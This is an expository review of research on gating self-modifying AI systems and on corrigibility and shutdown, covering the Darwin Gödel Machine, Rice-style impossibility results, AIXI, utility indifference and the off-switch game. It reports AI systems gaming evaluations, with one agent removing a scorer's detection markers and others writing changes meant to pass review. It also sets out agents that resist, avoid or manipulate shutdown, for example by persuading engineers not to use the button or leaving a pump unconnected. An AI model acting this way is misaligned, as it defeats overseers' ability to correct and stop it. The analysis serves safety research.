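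The machine also has to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this because he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. But engineers routinely adopt improvements they have tested without proving them.

### Benchmark scores instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with tests. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. An extra tool might improve a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its underlying language model was trained.

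The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a new agent. On the main benchmark, the system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on 200 in total if it is among the best so far.

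An agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. A higher score only makes the system more likely to choose the agent for further changes. Admitting lower-scoring agents turned out to be useful, because the line of agents that led to the best one includes two drops in score. Requiring a higher score at every step would have cut that line off.

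On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was almost a third smaller, probably because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that scored well by luck (the regressional case of Goodhart's law). The rest of the gain seems real, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, even though the search that produced it never used Polyglot.

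The design assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, drops this assumption and instead measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Agents in the original system can't edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Newer systems such as Hyperagents make the modification procedure itself editable, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports, so their agents can change more of the process.

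A gate based on scores can favour the wrong changes. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to reduce a language model's false claims that it had run its tools. One agent earned a high score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims, without solving the problem. Scores can also penalise correct changes. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after it audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

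### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no gate can eliminate both for all programs. In their model, every agent is a program $p$ with a true score $J(p)$, which may not be computable. A gate $V(p,q)$ always halts and outputs 1 to accept $q$ as a replacement for $p$ or 0 to reject it. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, meaning programs with $J(q) > J(p)$, and complete if it accepts all of them.

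A very simple score is enough for the proof. Let $J(p) = 1$ if $p$, when given the input 0, halts and outputs 1, and let $J(p) = 0$ otherwise. Let $p$ be a program that just outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. Now let $q$ be a program that calculates the gate's verdict on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

$$q(0) = 1 - V(p,q).$$

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about self-reference, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and isn't an improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another.

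Much of this was already known. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. With $p$ fixed, "is an improvement on $p$" is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. They add an explicit program to defeat any given gate, a similar result about searching for improvements, and an account of which restrictions restore the guarantees.

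The explicit program is contrived, but it has a practical counterpart in an agent that can query its reviewer or learn from past verdicts. Such an agent can predict what the reviewer will accept and then produce changes that pass review without being good.

### Searching, randomising and hiding

A searcher that has to find only one improvement, rather than judge every candidate as a gate does, can still be defeated, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the proposals. The searcher must return an improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, and never return anything else. The list that defeats it starts with a program $q$ and continues with copies of $p$ forever. The program $q$ runs the searcher on this list and outputs 0 if the searcher picks $q$ and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks $q$, it has picked a program that is not an improvement. If it doesn't,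 it has missed the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most one third. A deterministic program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. This program would be sound and complete, which is impossible.

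Hiding the gate's code is a more interesting case. For every gate there is still a program that it misjudges, so hiding the code does nothing for the guarantee. But a proposer that can't see the code can't construct that program in the way the proof does, so hiding it may do quite a lot for safety. Moser and colleagues caution that this protection wears off as the proposer learns from the gate's verdicts. Gates that consult a person fall outside the theorems, because a person isn't a computable procedure in this model. (This doesn't show that people are better judges.)

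### Tests with a time limit

The guarantees return if the gate uses a score it can always compute in finite time, such as $J_T(p)$, which is 1 if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps and 0 otherwise. If the searcher also limits the number of proposals and the time spent generating each one, it can run every candidate for $T$ steps and return the first one that beats the current program. The self-referential trick fails because $q$ would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than $T$ steps, so $q$ runs out of time and scores 0.

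This search is sound and complete for $J_T$ within its limits, but not for $J$. Moser and colleagues show how far the two can diverge over repeated updates. Take six tasks, and let the bounded score count correct answers that arrive within $T$ steps, while the true score counts all correct answers. Each update speeds up one slow answer and breaks another:

| Program | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
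|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is perfect for the bounded score accepts all three updates, and the true score halves. With $2k$ tasks, the same construction has $k$ updates, which raise the bounded score from 0 to $k$ and lower the true score from $2k$ to $k$. No program in the chain refers to the gate or tries to deceive anyone.

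The damage in this example has a limit. Every fast correct answer is also a correct answer, so the true score can never fall below the bounded one. In the table, the two scores are equal at 3. With a test that sometimes passes wrong answers, the true score has no such lower limit and could fall to zero while the measured score kept rising. A benchmark that leaves out safety sets no lower limit on safety either, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a self-improvement loop guided by such a benchmark could make misalignment worse with each generation.

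Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. The developers would then want to restore $p_0$, which is another reason to keep an archive of old versions.

### What the impossibility results leave open

These are worst-case theorems. They prove that every gate misjudges some program, but not that it misjudges any program its developers are likely to see. They also assume that the programs can be arbitrary. Suppose a chlorine controller may change only a table that lists a dose for each of 1,000 possible sensor readings. A gate can read all 1,000 entries and decide exactly whether a new table respects the 4-milligram cap. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because such tables can't express arbitrary programs. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about his machine, which will only ever deal with a limited number of events, whereas Rice's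 theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs. (A finite number of cases can still be far too many to check.)

Developers can also give up one of the two guarantees. A gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither is useful. Requiring a proof is a better compromise, because the gate is then sound if its proof system is. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements, but in their simple model this happens only because the old program's score of 0 can be unprovable. The old program may run forever without there being a proof that it does. If $q$ outputs 1, running it proves this, so every improvement on an old program known to output 0, such as $p$ above, has a proof. Requirements such as the dose cap are harder to prove for arbitrary programs, because the new program has to satisfy them for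 every input and may do so without there being a proof.

### Whether the preservation of safety is undecidable

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Let $\Phi$ be a rule that turns each program into its successor. In this paper, a program preserves its safety status if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Suppose that what the successor computes depends only on what the original program computes, that $\Phi$ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never answers is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Then preserving safety status is a non-trivial property of what a program computes, so no algorithm can decide it for arbitrary programs.

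The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's stronger conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will stay safe, and that lasting certification is therefore available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The paper's own example shows why. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and $\Phi$ produces a successor that answers at most the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "it will become unsafe" is right about every program known to be safe. The undecidable question in this example is whether a program is safe now.

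The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the successor reads the original program's answer to input 0 as the code of a second program, and answers input $y$ only if the second program hasn't halted within $y$ steps. A safe program then stays safe exactly when the second program never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. So some kinds of self-modification are unpredictable even from a safe starting point, though others are entirely predictable. For instance, the chlorine controllers with a fixed final step always respect the cap. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but only by giving up some capacity for self-improvement. This is the more useful result for a designer, who then has to decide which changes to permit.

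The same paper argues that using another AI system as a supervisor can't solve the problem. To judge everything a general system might do, the supervisor would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor too. But a gate can require the proposer to prove that a change is safe. A very simple program can check such a proof, even if only a very capable one could find it.

### Changes that carry proofs

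In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) recommends that systems that inspect and modify themselves use a small gate to check the evidence for each proposed change. The proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a search procedure, submits the evidence with the change and doesn't need to be trusted. Each change must satisfy a local policy, which designers choose so that changes that individually satisfy it together provide a global guarantee.

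Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rule for applying functions can be changed. The policy is that each change must be a conservative extension, which roughly means that everything that already worked keeps its result. The evidence is a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. In the interpreter, `(+ 1 2)` adds 1 and 2, but `(2 3 4)` has no meaning at first because it has a number where the function should be. One proposed change makes `(2 3 4)` multiply the three numbers, giving 24. The gate accepts this change because `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result.

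The global guarantee follows by induction. If each version keeps the results of the one before it, every version keeps the results of the original. Löb's theorem causes no difficulty here because the same gate checks each proof when it arrives, so no version has to accept a later version's proofs in advance. The difficulty might return at higher levels of the design, where the system can also change a gate's policy if the gate one level up approves. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

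Allowing only conservative extensions can still block good changes and admit bad ones, though. If the original interpreter computed 1 + 2 as 4, the policy would forbid the repair. It also places few restrictions on expressions that had no meaning before, so it would presumably admit a rule that makes `(2 3 4)` return 7. Gumbau Mezquita points out that even with a well-chosen policy, a system that must prove its safety can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker.

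### Staying open to correction

Designers who choose the wrong policy or benchmark will want to correct the system later. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that gates should protect the designers' ability to make such corrections. They call a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any sequence of permitted changes, it can still learn from new information that humans provide, such as corrections and revised constraints, and use that information in its decisions.

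For example, a chlorine controller might learn from the plant's running costs and its operators' corrections. If it keeps rewriting its learning rule so that corrections count for less, it can become almost impossible to correct while still passing every ordinary test of water quality, because those tests measure only what the controller does now. Amin's gate would also miss the problem unless its policy covered the learning rule.

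Wang and colleagues propose a gate that allows a change only if it maintains or improves performance and the changed system still responds to correction by at least a set amount. They say the system must not be able to rewrite the gate freely, or the gate would become another thing for it to optimise. They suggest putting the gate in protected hardware or leaving approval to an external system, and accept that each option has limits.

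Their experiment provides little support for the theory. They trained one classifier up to a limit and another well past it, then gave both the same small set of corrections. The corrections raised accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points for the first classifier and 0.44 for the second, with error ranges of 0.39 and 0.33, so the difference could easily be noise. Neither classifier modified itself. The paper presents the study only as a toy illustration, and the case for teachability rests on the argument about learning rules, which is plausible without the experiment.

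Teachability isn't sufficient for safety, since a teachable controller could still poison the town before anyone corrected it. Wang and colleagues agree, and also require acceptable present behaviour. Rice's theorem also makes teachability undecidable for arbitrary programs, because a program's responses to all possible corrections are part of what it computes. A working gate could test only a finite number of corrections, and a system that learned from all of them might still ignore the next one.

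## Optimality and shutdown properties that missed their purpose

Teachability is a new definition, and critics have had little time to look for its faults. Two older families of definitions have gone through several rounds of proof, counterexample and repair. One defines how an agent acts well in a world it doesn't know, and the other defines what it means for an agent to let people switch it off.

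### An ideal agent for an unknown world

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealized mathematical model of an agent that learns from rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on the history so far. The value $V_\nu^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

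AIXI starts with a universal prior, which gives a positive weight $w_\nu$ to every computable environment (roughly, every environment that a computer could simulate). It follows the policy with the highest weighted value,

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi .$$

No computer can run AIXI, so it matters mainly as a standard for real agents. A standard should be provably good in some sense, but no policy is best in every environment, because one environment may reward an agent forever for turning left at the start, while another rewards it for turning right.

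Hutter therefore proved that AIXI has a weaker property, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. His 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* gives the proof and describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

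Pareto optimality is necessary, but only because every policy has it, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some shared history $h$. A "buddy environment" reproduces $h$, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable because its program needs only a finite history and one action. But $\pi$ does better in it than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

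A chlorine controller that never orders any chlorine is therefore Pareto optimal, because in one computable environment the first milligram of chlorine ends all reward. Restricting the class to simpler environments doesn't help much, since this "buddy" environment has only finitely many states. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), restates the theorem for any class that includes all computable environments.

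### The choice of weights

An obvious repair is to give strange environments less weight. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its weighted value across environments, the same sum that AIXI maximises. AIXI gets the top score by definition, and most policies score lower.

But the score depends on the weights, which depend on the universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language used to measure how simple an environment is. Leike and Hutter show how bad the choice of machine can be. Their construction starts with any computable policy, such as never ordering chlorine. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves like $\xi$ until the agent departs from the policy and then gives zero reward forever. A mixture that gives $\nu$ weight $\tfrac12$ and $\xi$ weight $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$ is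 still a universal prior.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that has obeyed so far gives $\nu$ a probability of $1/1.1$, or about 91%. Its observations never change this while it obeys, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions until it disobeys. Ordering chlorine is worth at most $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.091$. If AIXI would expect a value above 0.1 under $\xi$ from continuing without chlorine, it therefore never orders any. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. Under a suitable dogmatic prior, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

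This gap remains open. The best-known mathematical attempt to single out a "natural" universal machine failed. One could instead require that a standard reference machine can simulate the chosen machine with a short program, but somebody would still have to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They acknowledge that the dogmatic prior is an unnatural construction, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that excludes it.

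### Agents that try everything

Asymptotic optimality avoids the choice of prior. An agent has the strong version if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value available from its current position:

$$V_\nu^*(h_t) - V_\nu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1},$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $V_\nu^*$ is the value of the best policy from there. In the weak version, only the average of this gap over time has to approach zero. These properties do exclude something. AIXI lacks even the weak version, because it may stop exploring too early. (Leike and Hutter, who consider only policies without randomness, list the strong version as impossible. A later agent called Inq, which explores at random, achieves it if it discounts the future geometrically or in a similar way.)

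The phrase "from its current position" allows a controller that has wrecked all its pumps to count as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better with wrecked pumps. Leike and Hutter already noticed that an agent could become weakly optimal by entering a trap, and that exploring enough to be optimal would mean taking actions the agent considered very dangerous.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a formal version of the second observation. They assume the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action brings a value approaching 1 (near-maximal reward forever).

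Suppose a strongly optimal agent keeps encountering some situation but tries a certain plan in it only seven times. Another computable environment matches the real one until the agent tries the plan an eighth time, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart from its experience. In the second environment, it misses this reward every time the situation recurs, so its value never approaches the best available. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often in every recurring situation that a program can recognise.

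One of these plans may destroy the agent. If each try destroys it with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. As a child, one of the authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never found out because he never tested it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

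More precisely, Cohen and colleagues prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when there is no longer a recurring, recognisable opportunity to bring it about with some fixed chance. When the event is the agent's own destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents.

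"Incapacitated" is a stronger word than the definition supports. An agent that permanently fenced off the only cliff in its world would count as incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues reply that anything as capable as a person or an autopilot has many ways to destroy itself, so losing all of them would mean losing most of its abilities. That seems right for agents with broad powers, though they grant that it doesn't apply to a chess program. For other events, inaccessibility may be welcome. If the event is "the controller poisons the town", the best outcome is for that event to become inaccessible while the pumps still work.

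The theorem also doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, or that exploration is dangerous in general. The problem comes from requiring near-optimal performance in every computable environment, including those that nobody has reason to believe in. Most work in reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible, but that assumption is false for a controller that can poison people.

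### Learning from a mentor

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor act, it is likely to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs. If the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and its planning horizon stays bounded, the probability that it hands over control tends to zero and its expected future reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. The probability tends to zero because Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot forever.

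In experiments, Mentee ran on a 10-by-10 grid where some squares dispensed rewards and others held traps that deducted 30 points at every later step. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor already avoided the only danger.

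Mentee no longer has to try everything, so its exploration is safe if the mentor is careful. But the theorem's guarantee still holds if Mentee falls into a trap while acting on its own beliefs. The theorem compares Mentee with what the mentor would achieve from Mentee's current position, and the mentor could do no better from inside the trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, not the agent as a whole.

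### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Staying out of traps is also a reason to want an off switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents. They then consider a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and ask for a utility function that satisfies five requirements:

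1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds new agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal operation and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down. The simplest design uses $U_N$ unless somebody presses the shutdown button, and $U_S$ if they do. But the agent then has an incentive to prevent the press if shutting down is worth less to it than carrying on, and to cause the press if shutting down is worth more.

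Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making the agent not care. His scenario has a person waiting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would normally have a reason to seize the detonator, but not if it were indifferent to the explosion. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent takes an action $a$, sees whether anybody has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is

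$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses,} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses,} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

The correction $f(a)$ subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down and adds the utility it would have expected from carrying on. Its expected utility is therefore $E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a]$ whether or not anybody presses the button. After a press, $f(a)$ is already fixed, so the agent maximises $U_S$ and shuts down.

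### An agent that won't pay for its button

Suppose the chlorine controller is installing a new pump. It can connect the pump to the shutdown button, which lowers $U_N$ by 1, or leave it unconnected. If it leaves the pump unconnected and somebody presses the button, the pump keeps running and $U_S$ is very low. The controller can also connect the pump and persuade the engineers that they will hardly ever need the button, which lowers $U_N$ by 2 in total.

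| Option | $U_N$ if no press | $U_S$ if press | Chance of press | Expected utility without $f$ | Expected utility with $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the pump | 99 | 50 | 10% | 94.1 | 99 |
| Connect it and persuade the engineers | 98 | 50 | 1% | 97.5 | 98 |
| Leave it unconnected | 100 | −1000 | 10% | −10 | 100 |

The engineers want the first option. Without $f$, the controller connects the pump but talks them out of using the button. Adding $f$ removes its reason to persuade anybody, but it then leaves the pump unconnected. For that option, $f = 100 - (-1000) = 1100$, so if somebody presses the button, the controller receives $-1000 + 1100 = 100$. The correction cancels the damage completely, so the controller would still receive 100 if the −1000 were minus a million. Soares and colleagues prove in general that an indifferent agent won't accept any loss of $U_N$, however small,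 to keep its shutdown behaviour working.

This defeats one of the method's purposes. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists three aims for the method, the first being that the AI should want to preserve the switch.

The indifferent agent can also have a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$ is 10 and the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press it.

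Soares and colleagues thought that reasoning about what an action causes, rather than what it is evidence for, might fix the coin problem, but they left this for later work. They considered the unconnected pump harder to fix, because compensation is central to how indifference works. A different version by Armstrong avoids that failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which can lead it to accept bad gambles, for example.

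The fourth and fifth requirements also conflict with each other, because an agent that pursues $U_N$ exactly until somebody presses the button can't give up some $U_N$ to keep the button working. The conflict remains until someone specifies how much $U_N$ the agent may give up. That amount shouldn't be unlimited, since the agent could then spend all its resources checking the button again and again.

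### Interruptions during learning

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, consider the narrower concern that a learning agent whose operators sometimes have to interrupt it to prevent harm might learn to avoid interruptions, perhaps by disabling the button that triggers them. They define an agent as safely interruptible, roughly, if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do.

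Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After an action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts the future. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses $r + \gamma\, Q(s',b)$, where $b$ is the action the agent actually takes next.

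Suppose a controller can flush a filter, which brings no immediate reward but allows a next action worth 10. Half the time, operators step in after the flush and make the controller idle instead, which is worth 0. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning still values flushing at 10, because it uses the value of the best next action rather than the one that occurred. Sarsa uses the action that occurred, so it values flushing at about 5 and learns to choose an uninterrupted task worth 6 instead. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extend the result to ideal, uncomputable agents in deterministic computable environments.

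This is the most successful definition in the family at addressing its own concern, which is that an agent must not learn from being interrupted to avoid future interruptions. But Yudkowsky points out in *Interruptibility* that this concern is only one part of corrigibility. The definition doesn't cover an agent that already understands the button and plans around it. And an agent that learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it has no more reason to connect its pump than the indifferent controller does.

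### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the agent a positive reason to accept shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot's objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human knows what the plan is worth, the human allows the plan only when it is good, so waiting has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot has a reason to keep the off switch working because the human's decision reflects information the robot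 lacks.

This reason to wait depends on the human being fairly rational and the robot being uncertain. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, and the robot prefers to act at once when $e$ is above 40%. If the robot is sure that the plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

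*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers players with private information. For example, the robot may learn from a sensor that its plan is worth 10, while the human, who can't see the reading, would sensibly switch the robot off. Waiting for the human's decision is then worth 0, so the robot goes ahead, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

### When the agent's model is wrong

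The most serious objection is that the robot can be mistaken about what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$.

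The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it estimates the action's expected value as at least 2. When $\theta = 1$, which happens 5% of the time, the action is disastrous and lowers the average value by 2.5. Even if every other case had the maximum value of 2, the average would be $0.95 \times 2 - 2.5 = -0.6$. A shutdown button doesn't help, because an order to stop is evidence that $\theta$ is probably 1, and the faulty system assigns that case a value of 54, the highest of any.

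The theorems about the off-switch game still hold under their assumption that the agent's beliefs about the human's goals are correct. But they cover the situations in which people need a shutdown button least. The button is mainly for emergencies in which other precautions have failed, and an error in the agent's model is one of the most likely causes of those emergencies.

Carey then tries some repairs. If programmers hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But if the system can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, a faulty system will take that route. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct system head for the button, so it never does anything useful. A simple form of utility indifference works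 if the detour leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the agent slightly better off, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's parts.

Carey recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. The hard-coded system partly achieves this, but the detour shows that it still falls short.

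### Giving up a requirement or an assumption

Elliott Thornley's work suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to any one utility function. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his 2024 theorem about agents that can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent others from pressing it. The theorem makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which options are available, and that it plans by working backwards from its later choices. Such an agent acts on its overall preference between continuing to run and being shut down. It prevents shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by continuing to run, and causes shutdown if it thinks the opposite. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference.

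A negative theorem like this is useful because it lists assumptions that designers could drop. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for agents with incomplete preferences, which don't rank some pairs of outcomes. This differs from indifference because an indifferent agent changes its mind for a penny, as in Carey's example of the small detour. An agent that can't rank "shut down" against "keep running" may still be unable to rank them after a penny is added to one side. That would remove the brittleness, but designers would still have to specify what the agent does when it can't rank its options.

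With non-Archimedean utilities, one consideration can outrank another so that no amount of the second makes up for losing any of the first. If obeying the button had this status, the controller would connect its pump, but it might also use all its resources checking the connection, which is the same problem as with "any price". The paper also states the shutdown problem with three requirements: the agent can be safely turned off, it neither blocks nor forces the shutdown, and it otherwise pursues its goals effectively. This list omits Soares and colleagues' requirement about new agents, so a solution could still leave the pump unconnected.

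*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) drops a different requirement and gives the agent the goal of shutting down. If such an agent escapes control and reaches its off button, it shuts itself down. The danger is that an agent without access to the button will manipulate or threaten people into pressing it. Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought.

### What counts as manipulation

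All these models need a way to distinguish legitimate influence on the engineers from manipulation. Soares and colleagues use a stand-in for manipulation, an action that sacrifices some $U_N$ to change the chance that the engineers press the button, but they say this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, an agent may spend extra effort making a new subagent corrigible, which may make the engineers less likely to press the button. This action meets the condition, but nobody would call it manipulative.

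*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post from May 2026, argues that these concepts probably have no useful True Name. They seem simple, according to the post, because people intuitively think of a person's free will as the uncaused source of their choices. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press seems to originate in Bob's will rather than Ahmed's, so Bob has manipulated Ahmed. Empowering someone means letting their will take effect, and a corrigible AI system leaves important outcomes to its supervisor's will. But choices and desires have causes, including conversations. The better an AI system can predict how each remark will change what somebody wants, the less sense it makes to ask whether the resulting choice is really theirs.

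The post considers several replacements. One compares what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI system had done nothing, but this counts telling them a relevant fact as manipulation. Another treats something as an agent if observers can predict its goals better than its individual actions, but a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still pass this test if they pursued them with a brilliant plan. A third requires the AI system not to care what people end up wanting. But the author wants AI systems to explain difficult truths, and doubts that a system can do this well without caring whether its listeners understand. The most promising suggestion compares people's conclusions with those they would reach after unlimited reflection in good conditions. The author thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know how to train a system to want it.

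The argument is strong against using the everyday concept as a formal target, but weaker against finding a formal replacement for it. People's intuitions about physics are also wrong in places, as the post acknowledges, but physicists still found rigorous counterparts for many intuitive concepts. The post presents its conclusion as a current guess and focuses on AI systems with brain-like motivation.

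Some parts of deception also seem easier to define than the whole. An AI system lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, however well it can predict the listener. Designers could use that definition to penalise lying, but a system can also mislead people with carefully chosen true statements. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would respond to such a penalty by searching for ways to change their beliefs that don't meet the definition of deception.

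## How researchers test a definition against the concern

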